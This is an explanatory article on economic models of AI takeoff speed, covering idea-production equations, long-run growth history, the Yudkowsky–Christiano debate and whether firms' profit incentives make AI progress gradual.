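# Economic models of AI takeoff speed and the role of firms' profit incentives

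## What takeoff speed means and how economists model the growth of ideas

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence (AI) moves from modest to transformative capability or economic effect. Much of the debate about it is over whether, and by how much, progress speeds up if AI helps to build better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

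Economists study takeoff speed with models they first built to explain why living standards keep rising. In these models, research produces ideas, ideas raise output, and firms fund research according to the profit they expect from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, warns that faster AI progress could outrun safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening.

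### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Researchers define takeoff speed differently, so two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call them fast. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days, so Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

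Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applied a general version of Christiano's test to estimates of past world output. He looked for cases where the economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when records are sparse. Other authors prefer a threshold for annual growth. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists William Nordhaus's threshold as 20 percent and Tom Davidson's as 30 percent.

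A different approach tracks what AI systems can do. The AI 2027 forecast dates its takeoff by milestones such as a "superhuman coder", a system that matches the best engineer at an AI company on any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. Other researchers measure the calendar time between two levels of automation. Davidson, for example, measures the time from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast of about three years for this period.

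These measures can give different results. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI that improves gradually but stays a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes the largest part. A reply to the post gives a numerical example. Suppose total output is human output plus AI output, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. AI output might then run 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300. Total output rises from about 101 to 200 over four years, then from 200 to 400 in the next year. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the total doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125. Over the four years before that, the total has risen by only about an eighth, so this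 takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a steady rate in both cases.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The measures could also diverge if narrow capabilities accelerated for some time with little visible effect on the economy.

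### Why ideas differ from goods

Most mid-twentieth-century growth models treated technology as arriving from outside the economy. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, modeled it as the result of research by profit-seeking firms. His argument starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't keep others from using it, as it would with an ordinary good. Any number of factories can follow the same design at once, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, an article on the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, contrasts ideas with capital. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do that for any number of workers.

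Romer gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, which is 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text gives the totals in trillions, but the error doesn't affect the ratios.) A second factory with another 100 workers would double output with no new design. Suppose that 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could build. A firm that doubled everything, including design hours, would then make 200,000 drives of 30 megabytes each, which is three times the original storage.

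Output is a function F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X stands for people, machines and every other rival input. Doubling X alone exactly doubles output, while doubling both A and X more than doubles it, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

If competition pushed the price of a disk drive down to its production cost, revenue would cover wages and capital but not the engineering hours spent on the design. A firm will therefore invest in a design only if it expects to charge more than production cost for a while, so it needs a way to stop competitors from copying the design, such as a patent or encryption. In Romer's model, new firms keep entering until the expected profit just repays the research. Larger markets attract more research and so produce faster growth. A trained AI model is much like the disk-drive design, because the developer pays for training once and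 can then run copies for many customers. Every copy still needs chips, though, and chips are rival.

### The Jones equation

Romer assumed that each researcher's output of new ideas rises in proportion to the ideas already known, so that a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. In 1995 Charles Jones, who also wrote the article on Romer, dropped that assumption. Many models of AI progress now start from his equation:

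dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When β is above 0, the larger A is, the more research it takes to raise it by another percent.

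For AI, Cunningham and colleagues let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. If A doubles, training takes half as much computing power. As a simple measure, they use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on its original task of predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

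Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

With a constant number of researchers, the numerator of this fraction stays constant while the denominator rises, so growth fades. Researchers still find new ideas, but each year they add a smaller percentage to the stock. If the number of researchers instead grows at rate g, the numerator grows at λ·g and the denominator at β times the growth rate of A. Growth settles at (λ/β)·g, where these two rates are equal.

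Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, with 100 researchers and A starting at 1. The researchers then add 0.1 to A every year, so A grows by 10 percent in the first year. Growth falls to 5 percent after ten years, when A has reached 2, and to 2.5 percent after thirty years, when A has reached 4. Hiring four times as many researchers would only double the annual addition, because of the duplicated effort. If the workforce grows by 10 percent a year, the growth of ideas settles at 5 percent. To keep ideas growing at 10 percent, the workforce has to grow by 20 percent a year indefinitely.

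### Elasticities, complements and substitutes

The exponents in the Jones equation are elasticities. Each is the percentage change in the output of new ideas when one input rises by 1 percent and the other stays fixed. The elasticity is λ for researchers and 1−β for the existing stock of ideas.

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, written r. More generally, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort in steady conditions. In the example, r is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues favour this form because it requires only two growth rates, rather than separate measures of duplication and difficulty. They also cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the elasticity of new ideas to old ones is well below 1, so steady progress there has taken an ever larger research effort. The value of r for AI software is a separate question, and it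 is disputed.

At an AI company "research effort" includes more than people. It also covers experimental compute, the computing power that runs research experiments, and the inference compute on which finished AI models run when they assist with research. How much one of these can make up for a shortage of another turns out to matter a great deal. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. The usual way to write this down is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For research effort R made from labour L and experimental compute E it reads:

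R = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a firm shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and R can grow without limit even if only one of them does. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how large R can get. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes L^a·E^(1−a).

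If a = 0.5 and there is one unit of each input, then R = 1. Multiplying labour by 100 while holding compute fixed raises research effort about 30-fold when σ = 2. When σ = 0.5, the same increase in labour slightly less than doubles research effort, and no amount of further labour will take it past 2. The value of σ would therefore matter greatly to a company that could run a million automated researchers on a fixed budget of experiments.

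### From feedback to explosion

Good's claim combines several ideas that are separate in the equations. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output returns as an input. Most technologies have some feedback, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and AI has had it for a long time. Full automation of research is a stronger condition, in which AI does all the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition, automatability, in which AI could match human researchers at equal cost but firms might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Many authors use "intelligence explosion" loosely for very rapid growth driven by AI improving AI, but Cunningham and colleagues use it strictly for capability that goes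 to infinity in finite time.

Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the total elasticity of dA/dt to A with outside inputs fixed. If this elasticity is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. In the original Jones equation the elasticity is 1−β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. AI adds a second route from A back to dA/dt, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps with research. The strength of that route is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in A makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that this 0.5 percent gain adds 0.3 percent to the flow of new ideas. With β = 1 the direct route contributes nothing, so the total elasticity is 0.3. Research goes faster than it would without AI, but the growth rate still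 falls.

Full automation does not necessarily change the conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the standard argument, in which AI systems replace the researchers and the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. Substituting this for L, with compute held fixed, raises the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. The new exponent exceeds 1 only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. In the earlier example r is 0.5, and replacing all 100 researchers with AI labour that grows along with A brings A to 4 in twenty years instead of thirty. By then, however, growth has fallen from 10 percent to 5, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

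Even where the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that trains through two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, so that its overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. They suppose that AI can speed up only the second process. A cannot exceed A₁ however large A₂ becomes, which is the same kind of ceiling as in the CES model but within the algorithms. Progress therefore speeds up briefly, then stalls until AI can improve the first process too.

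Self-sustaining acceleration does not imply an explosion in the strict sense either, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time. In the automated version of the Jones equation, it does lead to one. If λ = 1, β = 0.5, and A starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, A reaches 4 after ten years, 16 after fifteen and infinity after twenty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this result to the assumption that dA/dt is a fixed power of A. If dA/dt equals A·log(A) instead, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

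The paper's more practical objection is that each trip round the loop takes time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined in 1985 that computers would double in speed after two years, that researchers running on those computers would need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings within four years. This requires the time per round to shrink quickly towards zero. If designing and training a new system always takes some minimum time, even a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any date and capability stays finite.

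According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that anyone could shrink the time per round arbitrarily close to zero, and probably no one in the field expects a literal infinity. Ruling out a literal infinity is only modestly reassuring, because growth could still follow the explosive curve across many orders of magnitude before reaching a limit.

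## What the long record of economic growth suggests

The world's population grew by less than a thousandth of a percent a year before farming, and by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Part of the case for a fast AI takeoff rests on this record, because the growth rate may have risen through a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. Some researchers instead see a few separate jumps in the growth rate, and others doubt that the ancient figures can show any pattern.

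### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a model from two assumptions. The first is that every person has the same chance of inventing something useful. Since ideas are nonrival, everyone can use the invention, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology raises the food supply, population grows until income per person falls back to roughly subsistence.

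Output in the model is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land is fixed. With α at about two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. Putting the two assumptions together makes the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

dP/dt = kP²

A population growing at a constant 0.05 percent a year doubles in about 1,400 years. Under Kremer's equation, a population that starts at that rate is growing by 0.1 percent a year by the time it has doubled, so the first doubling takes only 1,000 years. Each later doubling starts from twice the growth rate of the one before and takes half as long, so the second takes 500 years and the third takes 250. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 2,000 years, at which point population is infinite.

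Kremer compared the equation with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The estimates are based on archaeology and anthropology before 200 BC, and largely on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses after that. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires. When he let growth depend on population raised to a power other than 1, the value in the simple model, his estimates of that power ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

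Kremer's other test compares regions, so it needs no long time series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of this order arising by accident at 1 in 120.

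Kremer's model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When he set the strength of the feedback to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, while the historical estimate is 0.36. Matching the Old World also required feedback about six times as strong as in his regressions. He suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the early population figures may explain the mismatch, but concedes that the simple equation may be at fault.

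### A sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into long stretches of steady exponential growth. He used estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived mostly from population figures. Hanson's preferred model joins three exponential modes with the CES formula, which lets a new mode either replace the old one sharply or blend with it.

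| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, the last of which doubles every 15 years. Both versions differed from the data by less than 2 percent on average. The best smooth curve of Kremer's type differed by 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004, although it has fewer adjustable parameters.

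In the preferred version, each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. The version with four exponentials gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson settled on a doubling time between a week and a month in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, quoted in Econlib (2008). He thought that machine intelligence at or above the human level could set off such a change.

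The next transition between growth modes could be short. Hanson points out in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that each earlier transition took less time than the economy took to double once under the old mode. If the next one follows this pattern, it would take less than about 15 years. In Hanson's illustration from the original paper, growth first picks up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did over the previous two million years.

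Two or three past transitions are very few to extrapolate from. Hanson's estimates for the date of the next transition ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on which regularity he assumed. His preferred version already fits the present poorly. If the old and new modes contributed equally in 2020, output should have been growing at the average of their two rates, between 5 and 6 percent a year, and speeding up. The World Bank expected world growth of 2.7 percent in 2025 and about the same through 2027, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. When he used only data up to 1900, his estimated date for industry moved from 2020 to 2060.

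### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) went back to a single continuous curve but added randomness. He wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His data on world output, in 1990 dollars, run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to about $74 trillion in 2019.

In Roodman's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, plus random shocks. A plague or a burst of invention lowers or raises output, and all later growth starts from the new level. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 in a later reply to a critic. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half and shortens the next doubling by about a third. This acceleration is gentler than Kremer's, but the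 doubling times still add up to a finite total.

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories, and actual world output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Starting from 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in 10^69. That figure is absurdly small because the calculation accounts for the randomness of history and errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

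There is good reason for such doubt, because growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the curve can easily explain, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 stood at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile when he repeated the exercise for those years. The four data points since 1990 all fell low in the simulated range. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the fitted model gives even odds of annual growth reaching 30 percent by 2043, which would require world growth to rise about tenfold in less than two decades.

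Roodman does not expect output to literally become infinite. New ideas take time to spread, and a growing economy can use up resources it depends on. When he added natural resources to a related model without randomness, output shot up and then collapsed. He takes the explosive result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard models suggest. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), the technical version of the work, keeps the median date of 2047 and contrasts it with the conventional view that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

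### How much the ancient data can show

All three authors depend on population estimates for periods with hardly any records. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and concluded that they ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at newer archaeological datasets and thought the best of them were weakly in tension with a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy.

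The apparent acceleration in population growth is sensitive to errors in the estimates. In the figures Kremer used, population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.061 percent from AD 1 to 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and the acceleration disappears. Even if the figures are right, growth from AD 1 to 1600 averaged only 0.073 percent a year, while Kremer's fitted line has it rising from about 0.09 percent to 0.28 percent over the same period.

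Garfinkel thinks a single break around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Kremer found some support for this in his own data, which show a break in 1800 if the sample ends in 1960. On this view, there is no long-standing trend to extend into the future, so there is less reason to expect another explosion in growth.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he objected that a series of exponentials should fit better than a continuous curve simply because it has more adjustable numbers. He also argued that growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are much better, and that three exponentials fit this period badly. He suspected that apparent jumps in growth happened when a small, fast-growing part of the world became large enough to affect the world total.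 An automated sector that doubled every year or two could also raise world growth this way, adding perhaps 5 percentage points by the time it made up a tenth of the economy.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, although growth still accelerates without limit when B is 0.55. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, and even that all the episodes are over. But he pointed out that episodes would not rule out an explosion. By Hanson's logic, the speed-up after the next one could come within days, and output would again head towards infinity.

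I don't think we can tell from the ancient data which of these readings is right. Growth clearly rose a great deal in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. This shows that a large, lasting speed-up is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when another might happen.

### Why the acceleration stopped

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Kremer's to world population. They announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half, as Roodman notes.

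A fuller version of Kremer's model accounts for this. Population growth has an upper limit, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person rises above subsistence. Higher income speeds up population growth in a poor society, but in a rich one people have fewer children, partly because education and higher wages make parents' time more valuable. After this change, which economists call the demographic transition, extra output no longer leads to more people and therefore more inventors.

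Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the transition to reconcile the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years with the steady growth rate of income per person in the leading economies over about the past 150 years. The Jones equation gives steady growth as long as the research workforce grows at a constant rate. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed long-term projections and found general agreement that growth in world output per person will keep falling in the coming decades.

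AI labor could restore the link from output to labor, because an AI company can add workers by spending revenue on chips to run more copies. Roodman gives a simple example in which output is invested in every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice as much labor, capital and skills is used with twice the technology. With four times as much to invest, the next round raises each input from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

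The feedback loop that AI restores could still be weaker than the old one. In Kremer's model of a farming economy, a 1 percent improvement in technology fed about 3 percent more people. Combined with the Jones equation, this means growth accelerates whenever r, the return to research, is above about one-third. For AI labor on a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds only about 1 percent more labor, so r has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. An economy with r between about one-third and 1 could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years, even though the same r would be too low for AI software progress to accelerate. Buying more chips would lower the required r, but it takes money and time.

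### The rising cost of new ideas

Growth in rich countries has stayed fairly steady only because research has expanded. In the United States, the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020). That article summarises *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort and progress across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially almost everywhere while progress per researcher fell sharply.

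The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

The chip figures alone are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, though people often cite this result that way. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Research effort grew 18-fold over roughly 45 years, or 6 to 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, well above the threshold of 1, even though chip research got much harder.

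Transistor density is only one measure of progress, and doubling it doesn't necessarily double a chip's economic value. A high r for chips also doesn't imply a high r for AI software. However, Bloom and colleagues do show that a constant research effort would have produced slowing growth.

### Electrification

Even a technology that eventually changes most of the economy can take decades to affect output. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, when electric motors' share of that power had passed one-half.

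Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, often over several floors. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved relatively little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to abandon a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one needed replacing.

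AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm can start using software without putting up a building. But if the largest gains again require reorganising work, AI could transform some firms years before the effect is visible in world output.

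## Chimpanzees, humans and firms that optimize for profit

Human evolution is another precedent for a sudden takeoff. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yet humans dominate the planet, and chimpanzees survive mostly where humans let them. If a modest change to an ape's brain had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI system might too.

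Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, used this comparison in 2008, when he and Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could become general enough to improve itself and far surpass the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. He argued that any one project produces only a few and gets the rest through trade and imitation, so it is no more likely to outgrow the world than a single firm is. But Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within weeks. They disagreed more about whether the growth would come from one project or many than about how fast it would be.

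In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a claim about returns on investment. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the one before, evolution should have slowed down on the way from early apes to humans. He saw no sign of such a slowdown in the growth of our ancestors' brains, and concluded that an AI project could also expect good returns from investing in better cognition. In terms of the Jones equation, a roughly constant research effort had produced progress that didn't slow.

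While debating takeoff with Christiano in an online chat, Yudkowsky argued that there must be some way to gain ability in many fields at once by adding a little to an existing design (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). His evidence was that relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, but the same kind of brain could later design nuclear power plants.

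### Christiano's answer

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepted that human abilities rose abruptly but gave a reason to expect AI to develop differently. Evolution favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring in its present surroundings. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for science or technology, and teaching the next generation barely benefits the teacher. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but that natural selection didn't favour.

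Selection pressures can also shift quickly. Once our ancestors lived in a way that rewarded learning from one another, evolution began to select for abilities it had not selected for before, and those abilities improved fast from a low base. On this account, the change was fast because selection had a new target, and it doesn't show that intelligence is a technology that normally advances in leaps.

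Firms, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a valuable system is easier to build than the system itself, so someone will build it and sell it first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half the money would probably have bought an AI that could transform the economy, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

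Christiano applied the same reasoning to generality. If an AI that can learn any subject is much more valuable than a specialised one, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first general AI should then appear early and be fairly weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but pointed out that a company could then give the system a hundred times more computing power, so a weak start doesn't imply that the next stage takes years.

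Christiano's position is closer to Yudkowsky's than the word "slow" suggests. He still expected the world economy to double in four years and then in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Did evolution miss something simple?

Christiano's explanation requires that chimpanzees could have become much better at culture without much else changing. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave this about a 50 percent chance. He was considering changes that a breeder selecting only for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, far less time than separates humans from chimpanzees.

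Ngo considered why other species have so little culture. He assigned a 45 percent probability to the view that the main reason is weak selection. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the speaker may lie or the listener may never return the favour, so an individual slightly better at it gains little. He assigned 40 percent to the view that culture isn't worth much to an animal with a chimpanzee's other abilities, and 15 percent to the view that it is too complex for such an animal to acquire. Either of the last two views would support a faster takeoff, because an AI system might likewise gain little from some skill until its other skills reached a certain level, and then gain a great deal.

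A steady improvement in memory or attention could make culture far more durable within a fairly short period, because skills last longer when learners make fewer copying errors. If each learner reproduces a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it lasts for about twenty, and at 99 percent for about a hundred. A whole culture would change more gradually than any single skill, because some skills are easier to copy and would become durable earlier.

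The post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that Christiano's explanation does not remove the leap in ability. Evolution works by small genetic changes, so if ability rose sharply, some small changes in design must make a large difference. Developers who aim directly at ability look for the steepest improvements, so they may be more likely to find such changes. A commenter replied that evolution had hardly selected for general intelligence until recently, and that progress since then could have been continuous. This reading seems at least as natural, because a few million years, though fast for evolution, contains more than a hundred thousand generations, each only slightly different from the last.

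Another difference is what each generation passes on. Genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learned during its life. Once humans became good at teaching, their knowledge could build up over thousands of generations, much faster than their genes changed. Some people expect a similar break in AI, in which a trained system starts to gain abilities much faster than its training process can add them. Pope rejects that inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

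AI companies have never had to start again the way animals did, because they copy code, data and designs from one model to the next. They usually discard the computation used to train the old model, but the loss is small. If each model takes ten times as much training compute as the one before, recovering the computation behind every earlier model would add only about 11 percent to the latest run. The analogy could become somewhat stronger if AI agents learned a lot on the job that their developers couldn't yet transfer to other copies. A way of pooling those lessons might then produce a jump like the one that teaching produced in humans.

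### Would firms find it first?

Ngo was more doubtful about the part of the argument that concerns firms. He gave only a 30 percent probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*, even though neural networks are now the basis of every leading AI system.

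A delay like this can make the eventual jump larger if ideas and computing power are complements, because a good idea that arrives ten years late can be applied on much more hardware. If they are substitutes, growth in computing power makes up for the missing idea and progress stays smooth. Ngo leaned towards complements because recent methods use insight mainly to get more out of computing power.

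He also questioned whether developers really select for usefulness. They set a training objective, and an automatic process adjusts the network in ways that nobody fully understands. If they train on the tasks that are easiest to score and hope that the resulting skills generalise, they are selecting for a proxy, much as evolution did. One commenter answered that the target matters more than the developers' skill. Even clumsy developers would gradually make AI more useful if they kept the most useful systems. This argument is convincing for abilities that customers can test and pay for, but less so for abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

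If Ngo's two estimates are independent, Christiano's whole argument has only a 15 percent chance of being right, as another commenter noticed. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, because a rebuttal of a rebuttal about chimpanzees leaves out most of the relevant considerations. He also gave a good reason to expect gradual change. A company can sell an AI system that handles half of a job because people can make up for what it does badly, whereas an animal that can do only half of what it needs to survive will die.

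Yudkowsky's main objection in 2021 was that firms seeking profit don't find every capability in advance. Investors pay for a line of research once they believe it will work, and by then someone else may already have pursued it. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with the transport industry as a whole. Many companies were investing billions of dollars in better software while a small team at Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Heavy spending on AI as a whole therefore doesn't guarantee heavy spending on the idea that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky also argued that having most of the ideas doesn't guarantee most of the income, and asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

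Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expected such jumps in performance to become rarer as spending grew, because rich competitors would already have taken the easy gains. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry had spent only $100 billion on research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

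Laws and slow institutions could also keep a weaker system from earning much before a stronger one arrives. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. A company with the technology for a fully self-driving car could build something far more dangerous before any regulator approved the car. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that at least one country would probably build them. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI could pass through all the intermediate stages Christiano expects without producing a four-year doubling of world output.

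The two struggled to agree on a bet. Christiano expected OpenAI's new coding assistant, Codex, to be worth less than $10 million a year at first and then to double in value roughly every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a massive leap within two. Companies have since sold a long series of coding assistants, starting with weak ones, which is closer to what Christiano expected. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his confident predictions were about what happens after AI becomes far more capable. But as Christiano complained, someone who allows for almost any outcome beforehand can't claim afterward that events supported his view.

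### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's argument assumes that important technologies usually improve by small steps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, tests this assumption on 38 historical trends. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a trend stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

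| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 39 |
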